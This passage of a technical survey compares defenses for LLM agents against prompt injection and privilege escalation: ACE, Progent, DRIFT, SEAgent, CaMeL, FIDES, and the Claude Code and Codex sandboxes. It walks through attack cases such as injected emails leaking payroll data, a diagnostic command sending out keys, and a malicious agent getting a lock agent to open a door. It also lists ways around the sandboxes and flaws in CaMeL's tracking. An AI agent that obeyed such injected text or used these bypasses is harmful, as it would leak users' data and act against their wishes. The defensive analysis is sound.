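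Before running anything, ACE checks where data would go. In a simple version, every piece of data has a label, such as {financial} or {medical, personal}, and every tool has a clearance of the same kind. If the plan passes data with labels *x*₁ to *x*ₙ to a tool with clearance *f*, ACE requires that

*x*₁ ∪ … ∪ *x*ₙ ⊆ *f*.

The tool must have clearance for every category in its input, and its output then gets the label *f*. In one of the paper's examples, ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details, labeled {financial}, and passes them to an email tool cleared only for {personal}. The check also covers indirect leaks, such as a program that writes a 0 or a 1 depending on a secret.

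These labels are coarser than CaMeL's data tracking. If the drive has clearance for financial data, everything it returns counts as financial. The email tool then needs that clearance to attach the annual report, and the label check would also let it attach the payroll. In the original errand, the plan still protects the payroll because it specifies which file to send. But if the user asks ACE to send John "the file he asked for", the plan has to take the file name from John's email, and the labels don't restrict which file that is.

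Finally, ACE runs the program and each tool in separate containers, which are closed-off environments with their own limited permissions. A trusted component called the orchestrator passes data between the containers and checks that it has the right type. The three attacks all failed when Li, Mallick and colleagues tried them on ACE. In the attack where Quick Ride returned text instead of a price, the user saw an error for Quick Ride and the correct fare for Metro Hail.

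### ACE's results

ACE did not run the attacker's tool in any of the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, whichever model it used. The design almost guarantees this result, because the hostile text arrives after ACE has finalized the plan. But "security" in this test means only that the attacker's tool didn't run, so a false price that passed the type check would not count as a failure.

Utility varied much more. The expected tool ran successfully in 83.6 percent of cases with GPT-4o and 85.3 percent with GPT-4o and o3-mini together, but in only 60.7 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60.2 percent with Qwen-2.5-72B. With Claude, ACE often failed to match the expected tool to anything in the plan, while with Qwen the program more often failed during execution. Li, Mallick and colleagues did not run the same models without ACE, so it's unclear how many of these failures ACE caused.

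On a second suite, Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's tool 3 times in 2,000 trials, and utility was at least 86 percent with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers don't count these 3 cases as violations, because the tool's description suited the task and the injected text played no part. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of prompt injection, but a malicious tool with a suitable description could get into the plan the same way.

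The LangChain tasks allow a rough comparison with IsolateGPT:

| Tasks | IsolateGPT, GPT-4 (% correct) | ACE, GPT-4o (% correct) | ACE, GPT-4.1 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 26 single-letter tools | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Questions about linked data tables | 95 | 81 | 86 |

ACE did worse on the harder tasks despite using newer models. A likely reason is that its planner has to plan for tools it has never seen, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

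Li, Mallick and colleagues point out that ACE is faster, taking 11.7 seconds with GPT-4.1 on single-tool tasks, while IsolateGPT took 39.2. The comparison is weak evidence about the designs, because most of IsolateGPT's time came from the older model and the basic agent software. Wu and colleagues' system without isolation took 32.0 seconds on the same kind of task. With GPT-4.1, ACE cost between 1 and 27 cents per request, rising with the number of tools it had to compare.

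ACE handles single requests, not continuing conversations. Li, Mallick and colleagues also can't prove that its data checks catch every leak, because even restricted Python is too complicated for a formal proof. They suggest a purpose-built language instead.

### What the operating system can enforce

IsolateGPT and ACE both rely on the operating system to keep programs apart. IsolateGPT limits which system functions each process can call and how much memory and processor time it can use. It also restricts each application's network requests to that application's own domain. This kind of boundary, called a sandbox, can work without the planning described above.

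A sandbox controls which files a program can read or change, which other programs it can affect, and where on the network it can connect. These limits apply while the program runs, no matter why the model ran it, and they also cover any programs it starts. This matters for agents that write and run code, because nobody can tell everything a command will do from its text.

These controls mostly don't apply to the stranger's email. The annual report and the other documents are on a cloud drive, not in local files, so attaching any of them uses the same permitted connections to the drive and email services. The sandbox can block the email service altogether, but it can't determine whether a permitted email should contain a given file, because that depends on the contents of the message and on what the user asked for.

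### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, the typed commands that an agent uses to run programs. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. It works on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment within Windows, but not on Windows itself.

With the sandbox on, commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Anthropic says the same limits apply to any "scripts, programs, or subprocesses" that a command starts. Network traffic must go through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks the name of each destination. The list of approved destinations starts empty, and in the ordinary manual mode the user decides on each new one. The proxy should stop the earlier attack that leaked secret keys through an address lookup, because it looks up an address only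 after approving the destination.

The sandbox also blocks commands from changing many of Claude Code's settings, the route that attackers used against Amp. By default, though, commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Users can block access to those files. In some cases, they can instead give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in requests to an approved site. This keeps commands from copying the key, but a fooled agent can still use it on that site.

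Anthropic lists several ways around the sandbox boundary. The proxy does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, so approving a broad domain such as github.com can give an attacker somewhere to send stolen data. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a second model reviews that retry, or it runs without review. Users can turn these retries off. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default.

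The largest gap for cross-application attacks is that MCP servers on the user's computer run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, also run this way. Claude's built-in file and web tools are outside the sandbox too, but they follow separate permission rules. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or a similar sandbox to bring these inside one boundary. This protects the rest of the computer, but it doesn't separate the email server from the drive server, since both are in the same container and the same model uses them.

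Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes a sandbox that is on by default, blocks network access for commands, and typically limits writing to the current workspace. The sandbox also runs directly on Windows, unlike Claude Code's. In the cloud version, each job runs in a container. Passwords and keys are available during setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work, so a later injection can't steal them from the container. Users can turn off the local sandbox and all approvals with a single option.

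Codex treats calls to connected applications separately from shell commands. It can ask for approval when a tool declares side effects, and it always asks when a tool declares itself destructive. A malicious tool could leave out these declarations, since each tool supplies its own.

OpenAI's other advice is closer to the idea behind IsolateGPT. Its *Sandbox security* tells developers to use separate environments for users or workloads that must not share data. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The protection these rules give still depends on what the approved services can do, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

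Agents that operate a desktop have even less separation between applications. When Claude opens applications and controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, and Anthropic relies on a permission prompt for each application. A user who approves both a browser and a terminal gives the agent the two applications that the AI ClickFix attack needed.

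## Limiting which tools an agent may call, and how

A policy on tool calls can control things a sandbox can't, such as whom the agent sends messages to. Before a call runs, ordinary software can check its tool name and its arguments, such as a recipient and an attachment.

For tool calls, the earlier policy function becomes π(*t*, *v*, *h*), where *t* is the tool the agent is trying to call, *v* is the arguments, and *h* is the task's history so far. Some policies ignore *h*, and the simplest also ignore *v*.

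### A small policy for the errand

For the errand of replying to John and attaching the annual report, a developer might write these rules:

| Tool | When the agent may call it |
|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Always |
| Open a file on the drive | Always |
| Send an email | The recipient is John, any attachment is the annual report, and the agent has sent no other email during this task |
| Anything else | Never |

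The agent can still finish the errand, but it can't write to the stranger, delete anything, or send John a second email. The policy can enforce the last of these limits only by checking the history.

These rules still permit a leak. Suppose an attacker has taken over John's account and uses it to email the agent an instruction to look up the payroll. The agent opens the payroll file, then sends John the annual report with everyone's salary pasted into the message. Each call satisfies its own rule, but together they leak the salaries.

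The earlier policy, which let the agent open only the annual report, would prevent this, but the agent may need to look through several files to find the right one. The policy could instead block all messages once the agent has opened any other file. That would stop the leak, but it would also block a harmless reply from an agent that had opened last year's report by mistake. To block only the leak, the system must track data as well as calls, so that it can detect whether a message contains payroll data.

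### The command that Claude Code allowed

Claude Code's list of commands that could run without approval was a policy that depended only on *t*. That list included the network diagnostic command that leaked secret keys in the attack described earlier.

The command checks whether another computer responds, which sounds safe. Whoever listed it apparently overlooked that its argument could carry data out of the machine.

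Christodorescu and colleagues object that the agent could use the command with any arguments at any point. A condition on *v* could have limited the command to computers that the project uses, and a condition on *h* could have withdrawn it once the agent had read the file of keys. Removing the command from the list would also have stopped this attack, but an allow-list of names is safe only if every command on it is harmless with any arguments, which is very hard to establish for shell commands.

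### Progent: rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks both the tool and its arguments. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent does the following:

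1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It checks the "forbid" rules and blocks the call if any of them applies.
3. It checks the "allow" rules and lets the call through if the arguments satisfy one of them.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else. It normally returns the explanation. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

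Organizations, developers and users can write fixed rules for all tasks. A language model writes more rules for each task, using the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. The fixed rules take priority, so a call they forbid stays forbidden. Where no fixed rule applies, the task's rules decide, and they can allow calls that the fixed rules alone would have blocked by default. The paper's claim that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed rules alone therefore doesn't follow from its algorithm.

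Progent takes account of history by changing its policy as the task proceeds, though its rules cannot refer to earlier calls. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. From the list, the agent learns that it must post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so it needs permission to read other emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can limit messages to that name.

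Each change goes through several steps. A model first decides whether the latest call might justify an update, based on the request and the call but not on what the call returned. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies the new policy *P*′ automatically only when

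*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If a new policy allows any call that the old one didn't, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

In the example, one of the recent emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the instruction fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver will detect an expansion of permissions. But the solver also classes the permissions for Alice's list as an expansion, and its logic can't distinguish the two, so whoever approves the changes has to tell them apart.

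### How Progent did

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, with little change in utility. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

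In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically. The paper presents this as the worst case, in which a user agrees to everything. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0 percent, which came from the model writing good policies against attacks that mostly weren't aimed at it.

The attack success rate on AgentDojo also depended on how policy updates were handled. With the initial policy fixed for the whole task, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. Among the fully automatic settings, refusing every expansion of the policy gave the lowest rate. Human review reduced the rate to zero, but that test assumed an idealized reviewer who would never approve a malicious recipient or unrestricted money transfers. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to read.

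Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it lowered the attack success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. In the same comparison, a tool filter like the one described earlier allowed more attacks to succeed than Progent did and lost more utility. The filter can only block a tool entirely or permit every use of it, much like the Claude Code list.

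A bad policy undermines these protections. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls Progent's guarantees "policy-relative" because they cover what the rules specify, and Progent has no general way to track where data came from. Progent also assumes that tools work as described, and it does not cover attacks that only change what the agent writes or recommends. For this reason, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the user toward a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, which would fool a person too.

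Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers, without changes to the agent's code. The proxy doesn't check calls to built-in tools that bypass it, so mediation is incomplete. Developers can close this gap by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

### DRIFT: a planned sequence of calls

Progent's policy lists permitted calls without fixing their order. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also plans the sequence. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model turns the user's request into the shortest sequence of calls that should complete it. The model also writes a checklist for each call's parameters, including which values should come from earlier calls. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected request for one from London to New York would use the right tool but fail the checklist.

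In DRIFT, a validator compares each call with the plan. If the agent proposes a tool outside the planned sequence, a model classifies the tool as "read", "write" or "execute". Write tools change data, and execute tools interact with third parties, for example by sending an email. DRIFT allows unplanned reads, on the grounds that they rarely harm the user directly. For write and execute tools, a model compares the new sequence with the original plan and the user's request. If it judges that the agent is still working on the task, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise DRIFT asks the user, which was counted as a refusal in the tests.

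Approving reads automatically is a weak point. In the errand, it would let the agent open the payroll. A request for a web page may also look like a read, although its address can carry data out. The Claude Code list has the same oversight.

In the last component, the injection isolator, a model reads each tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request, and a separate program removes them before the result enters the agent's context. This can stop attacks that don't involve a forbidden tool call, such as a hotel review that tells the agent to recommend a particular hotel. But it depends on the model recognizing the hostile text, so it provides no firm guarantee.

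Li, Liu and colleagues added the components one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Utility without attacks (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.6 | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.2 | 36.2 | 2.1 |
| With the validator added | 58.5 | 45.8 | 5.4 |
| With the isolator added too | 57.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 |
| Isolator alone | 61.5 | 50.1 | 9.0 |

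The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks but reduced utility by 20 percentage points. Adding the validator, which allows departures from the plan, restored about 15 of those points but more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the isolator lowered that rate again, so the full system's low rate depends partly on a model reading hostile text correctly.

Full DRIFT also lowered the attack success rate for stronger agents, from 51.7 to 1.7 percent for GPT-4o and from 37.1 to 1.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's utility stayed at about 71 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility without attacks dropped from 78.3 to 73.4 percent. The GPT-4o-mini version used 2.4 million tokens on the AgentDojo tasks, nearly three times as many as the undefended agent.

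Li, Liu and colleagues compared DRIFT with an earlier version of Progent. With GPT-4o, similar shares of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded (1.7 percent for DRIFT and 2.2 percent for Progent), and Progent had higher utility without attacks. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Progent's attack success rate rose to 9.4 percent, while DRIFT's was 1.4 percent. The researchers suggest that writing a new policy is harder for a small model than classifying a tool or answering yes or no about one call. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

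### SEAgent: when one agent acts for another

Suppose a user installs a web search agent from an outside developer on a system where another agent controls the front door's smart lock. The search agent has no tool for opening the door, but its developer has given it hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the door before each search. The lock agent treats the request as legitimate and opens the door.

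Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, used a malicious search agent to get a lock agent to open a door. They carried out the attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a system in which agents broadcast messages to one another. The lock agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority. A policy that lists each agent's permitted tools wouldn't stop the attack, because the lock agent needs permission to open the door. Instructions on a web page can also make a search agent send the same request, even if its developer isn't malicious.

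SEAgent is a defense against privilege escalation, which its paper defines as any tool call or message outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. That set is usually impossible to work out in advance, so SEAgent looks for suspicious routes that information takes through the system. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every agent.

Before the system runs, a language model labels its parts and a person checks the labels. Each tool gets five attributes: what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. An agent gets one attribute, for whether it comes from a verified source. As the task runs, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and returned result. Its rules describe forbidden paths through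 this graph. For example, one rule denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie in between. In the smart lock attack, the graph contains the path

search agent → lock agent → door tool,

so SEAgent blocks the last step and warns the user.

Progent could probably block it as well, if a single policy covered the whole group of agents, because a web search doesn't require opening a door. Shi and colleagues tested Progent this way on a coordinator with six specialized agents, and it stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had previously succeeded. SEAgent's rules don't have to be rewritten for each task, but it allows a call when no rule matches, whereas Progent blocks it.

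SEAgent's rules can also be too blunt. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns unvetted outside content to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. If the mailbox is labeled as the first kind of tool and email sending as the second, SEAgent would block the reply to John. Another rule stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. This would prevent the payroll leak, but it would also block the annual report, because the label applies to the drive tool rather than to individual files. Administrators can add exceptions based on a call's arguments, but this requires some of the same work as writing policies for particular tasks.

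### What SEAgent stopped, and what it cost

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on either AgentDojo or InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1 percent of attacks succeeded without a defense, and 0.8 percent succeeded against IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues also extended InjecAgent with hostile text in a database that the agent consults. These attacks succeeded 43 to 55 percent of the time against IsolateGPT when the text reached its central hub, and never against SEAgent. The researchers tested the attack between agents in a case study because they knew of no large test suite for such attacks.

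The SEAgent paper measured the system's effect on ordinary work with a different suite, API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks. Measuring utility on AgentDojo would have been a harder test of the rules, because in many of its tasks the agent gets outside content and then acts on it.

| API-Bank tasks | Correct calls, no defense (%) | Correct calls, SEAgent (%) | False positives, SEAgent (%) | False positives, IsolateGPT (%) |
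|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 70.3 | 74.7 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Two tools | 79.3 | 71.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| Three or more tools | 63.4 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

SEAgent wrongly flagged only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labeled as unvetted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false positives. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also allow attacks through its pages.

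In this test SEAgent was about as fast as the undefended agent. In a second version that included SEAgent's memory component, which selects earlier messages to bring into the current context, average correctness was 68.3 percent, compared with 73.0 percent without SEAgent. On tasks with two tools, correctness dropped from 74.4 to 50.0 percent, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. On longer tasks with several agents, selective memory reduced token use by roughly a third. The researchers did not label tools or enforce the rules in those longer tests, so the results don't include the effect of wrongly blocked calls.

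### Should a policy change during a task?

Hostile text cannot alter a policy that never changes, but Xiang and colleagues argue that such a policy also prevents agents from doing a lot of ordinary work. For example, a developer might ask an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent may learn only while working that the evidence is in a particular log, and only the log may show which code needs changing, so nobody could have listed those files at the start. A plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, but an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to choose which branch it takes.

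A fixed plan can also fail to prevent an attack. CaMeL doesn't change its plan after reading outside data. Ji and colleagues tested it with a request to give the user's daughter access to a house. Her ID was supposed to be in a recent message, but hostile text in that message supplied the attacker's ID instead. CaMeL followed its plan and let the attacker in.

Changing the policy is risky because the information that justifies a change usually comes from outside and may contain hostile instructions. Xiang and colleagues criticize Progent for giving unrestricted tool output to the model that writes its policy updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a similar objection. An attacker has to get past two prompts, one for deciding whether to update the policy and one for writing the update, but the defense still relies on a model to filter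 out hostile instructions.

Progent's current version, published under a new title, answers part of this criticism well. The solver checks the model's proposed policy changes, so a fooled model can propose new permissions but can't grant them. This protects a user who refuses bad proposals or a system that refuses all expansions, but not a user or system that accepts everything. Automatic narrowing has a smaller problem. Hostile text could get the model to restrict the agent to messaging the wrong person, and the solver would accept the change because it adds no permissions.

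DRIFT keeps raw tool output away from the model that judges departures from the plan. Xiang and colleagues agree that this gives attackers less to exploit, but think attackers may still be able to steer the sequence of calls and mislead the judge. They would prefer to limit what the model decides as well as what it sees. For example, to answer a question about a company's revenue, a model could write a small program that accepts only a number from the right cell of the right table, and the system would discard the rest of the page. They haven't tested these proposals.

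In Progent's tests, allowing policy updates improved both security and utility, and most updates narrowed the policy. In DRIFT's tests, by contrast, departures from the plan made attacks more successful until the isolator removed hostile text. Both teams reported that attacks tailored to their own defenses did only slightly better. But few AgentDojo tasks require the plan or policy to change, so the results provide little evidence about tasks that do.

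Li, Liu and colleagues looked separately at six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4o-mini. The undefended agent completed 25.7 percent of attempts, DRIFT 17.8 percent, and CaMeL none. On AgentDyn, a harder suite of open-ended tasks built by some of the same researchers, every defense tested performed poorly, although DRIFT had the best balance of security and utility. These results are decent evidence that agents need policies that can change, but much weaker evidence that anyone can yet change them safely. Progent's figure of 6 percent of updates needing user approval also comes from AgentDojo, so users with more open-ended work should expect to be asked about a larger share.

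## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

The small policy in the last section checked calls but didn't track data, so an attacker with John's account could get salaries pasted into a permitted email. Information-flow control tracks data by labeling each piece and passing the label on to anything made from it. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics in 1976, and several groups have recently applied it to agents.

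### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts, (*t*, *R*). The first part, *t*, is T for trusted data and U for untrusted data, which an attacker may have written or changed. The second part, *R*, is the set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

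(*t*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*t*₂, *R*₂) = (*t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

The combined trust, *t*₁ ⊔ *t*₂, is T only if both inputs are trusted. The set *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ contains only the people who may read both inputs. The result is therefore at least as restricted as either input.

Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels. The trust check lets a call with real consequences run only if both its arguments and the data that led the model to make the call are trusted. For calls that send data out, the secrecy check requires that the recipients *C* all be among the data's permitted readers *R* (*C* ⊆ *R*).

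If John is a colleague, the labels for the errand might look like this:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| John's email | Untrusted | The user, John |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | The user, the stranger |
| The annual report | Trusted | All staff |
| The payroll | Trusted | The user, the payroll team |

A strict trust check would stop the agent from quoting John's own email back to him. Costa and colleagues therefore also describe a looser check that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the text of the message.

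Under that version, the agent can send John the annual report because he is one of its readers, but it can't send the stranger either file. If someone using John's account asks for the payroll, any text made from his email and the payroll has the readers {user, John} ∩ {user, payroll team} = {user}, so the agent can't send it to John. The agent could still send a reply based on last year's report.

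Each check, used alone, also permits some actions that the other would block. The secrecy check would keep the payroll private, but the stranger could still get the agent to delete emails. The trust check would stop the stranger from triggering anything, but a user could still deliberately send the payroll to an outside accountant, which some organizations would want to allow.

### Why labels spread

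All of this requires that the system can track which data went into each message. It can't when a single model reads everything, because a language model leaves no reliable record of which parts of its context influenced its output. The safe rule is then to give the output the combined label of the whole context.

In the errand, the mailbox search puts both emails into the context. Neither sender may read the other's email, so the combined label is (U, {user}). Everything the model writes and every call it issues from then on has this label, so the agent can no longer send anything to anyone, including the reply to John.

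The context's label can only get more restrictive as the agent reads more, so the policy may permit very few actions by the end of a long task. Costa and colleagues saw this when they added labels and policies to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and tested it on AgentDojo. In three of the four groups of tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without them. Travel tasks were the exception, because the policies let many of the travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data.

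One remedy is to work out what influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that picks out the relevant messages and has the model answer again from those alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label. CaMeL and FIDES instead keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Both build on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted data, and a quarantined model that can't call tools reads that data.

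### CaMeL: a program whose values have labels

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented at the machine-learning security conference SaTML in 2026, the privileged model writes its plan as a program. The errand would go like this:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that finds John's last email, fetches the annual report, gets a reply drafted and sends both to John.
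2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from the text of John's email, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as the draft reply.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and its permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything the program computes from it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that examines the tags on the arguments. If the policy refuses, the call doesn't run.

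The stranger's email can't add a step, because the program is complete before anything opens the mailbox. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. Hostile text can still change the values the existing steps use. If the user says "send John the file he asked for", someone using John's account could ask for the payroll file, and the program would fetch it. But CaMeL, unlike ACE, tags each file separately, so its policy can block the program from sending the payroll file to John, who isn't allowed to read it.

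*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while letting agents complete about as many tasks as before. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, which CaMeL's designers place outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the attacker's text, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack.

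The interpreter is the part most likely to contain mistakes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyze in advance, such as errors that redirect the program while it runs. It recommends a purpose-built language, as ACE's designers did for their own system. Garby and colleagues found three specific flaws in CaMeL:

- CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch of the program that runs. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the balance is high.
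- When an attempt fails, CaMeL tries again from a loop outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.
- When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treats the value as trusted.

The first two flaws can be exploited only when a program happens to leak data in the right way, and an attacker has little influence over the model that writes the program. The third seems more worrying because many ordinary programs insert something from an email into a sentence or a file name.

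### FIDES: hiding only what would spread

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner anything that wouldn't make the context more restricted and stores the rest in named variables. After a mailbox search, the planner might see who sent each email and when, with a variable name in place of the text. The planner can then choose John's last email and pass its text to another tool. Because the planner hasn't read the text, its decision to call the tool stays trusted even though the text is untrusted.

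Sometimes the planner can't continue without knowing what a variable contains. It can open the variable, and the context then takes on that variable's label. It can also ask an isolated model a question about the contents and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES includes the answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer, which carries one bit, differently from free text.

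Suppose the user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The planner has the isolated model check for a request and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. A hostile email could create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the planner send files.

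Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The third agent keeps untrusted data in variables that it cannot read.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
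| Variables only, with policies | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. Compared with the ordinary agent without policies, FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower, averaged over the four groups. Most of that loss comes from working with variables, which GPT-4o often mixed up. Even with the policies off, FIDES was 23.7 points behind. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better and doubled FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies to 16 points.

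Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, about the same as the 20 that got past a simple tool filter. With policies, the researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES. AgentDojo itself recorded three, which the researchers discounted after inspection. Their reasons for discounting cases include that the policy allowed the action. The test also made a low count easier to get. The researchers labeled a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could come from a field they had wrongly trusted. In real use, someone has to decide in advance which fields an attacker can write to.

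FIDES protects secrets that the agent copies or computes with, but not secrets that its choice of actions reveals. If an agent emails John only when the payroll is over budget, he can infer that it is over budget even if the email doesn't mention the payroll. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean refusing almost every outgoing call once the agent had read a secret.

### Passing only numbers and choices

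In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (September 2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues rely on data types alone. The quarantined side of their design may pass the privileged side whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list that the developer wrote, but never free text. They argue that none of these types can express an instruction, so the privileged model can safely read the values and base its decisions on them. The design doesn't need labels or a policy for each tool, but a developer has to work out which few facts the privileged side needs for each application.

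They built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent reads product reviews that may be hostile. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each, along with the number of reviews. The researchers tested it on 500 shopping requests.
- A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns only time slots. The privileged model can read the user's calendar but not the emails. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar through a variable that the privileged model can't read. The test used 100 pairs of people with made-up calendars.
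- A bug-fixing agent works from public bug reports. The quarantined model reads a report, finds the fault in a read-only copy of the code, and passes on a file number and some line numbers. The privileged model writes the repair without seeing the report. The test used 247 real bugs.

No attacks succeeded against any of the three agents. Jacob and colleagues report no loss of usefulness for the first two, but don't claim the same for the bug fixer, which has to repair a fault that nobody has described to it.

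Each test looked for one specific outcome, such as the bug fixer creating a particular file or the calendar agent leaking a code word. A number can still be false, since a hostile bug report could direct the agent to the wrong lines, and reviewers who control most of a product's reviews could change the median, as the researchers acknowledge. Some types can also carry more information than others. A list of line numbers can be long enough to encode a sentence, even if a model is unlikely to read it as one. FIDES handles this more carefully by ranking its types by how much information they can hold.

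Jacob and colleagues point out that the standard dual-LLM pattern couldn't support any of these three agents, because its privileged model receives no information from the untrusted side. FIDES's restricted questions could probably support them, but its evaluation left that feature out because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

### Agents that use a screen

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Screens make these defenses harder to apply. An ordinary screen agent looks at a new screenshot before every action, but a privileged planner must not see screenshots because they are untrusted data. Policies are also limited by the semantic gap described earlier, because a click specifies only coordinates. The researchers therefore left out the data-flow policies and tested only the separation between the two models.

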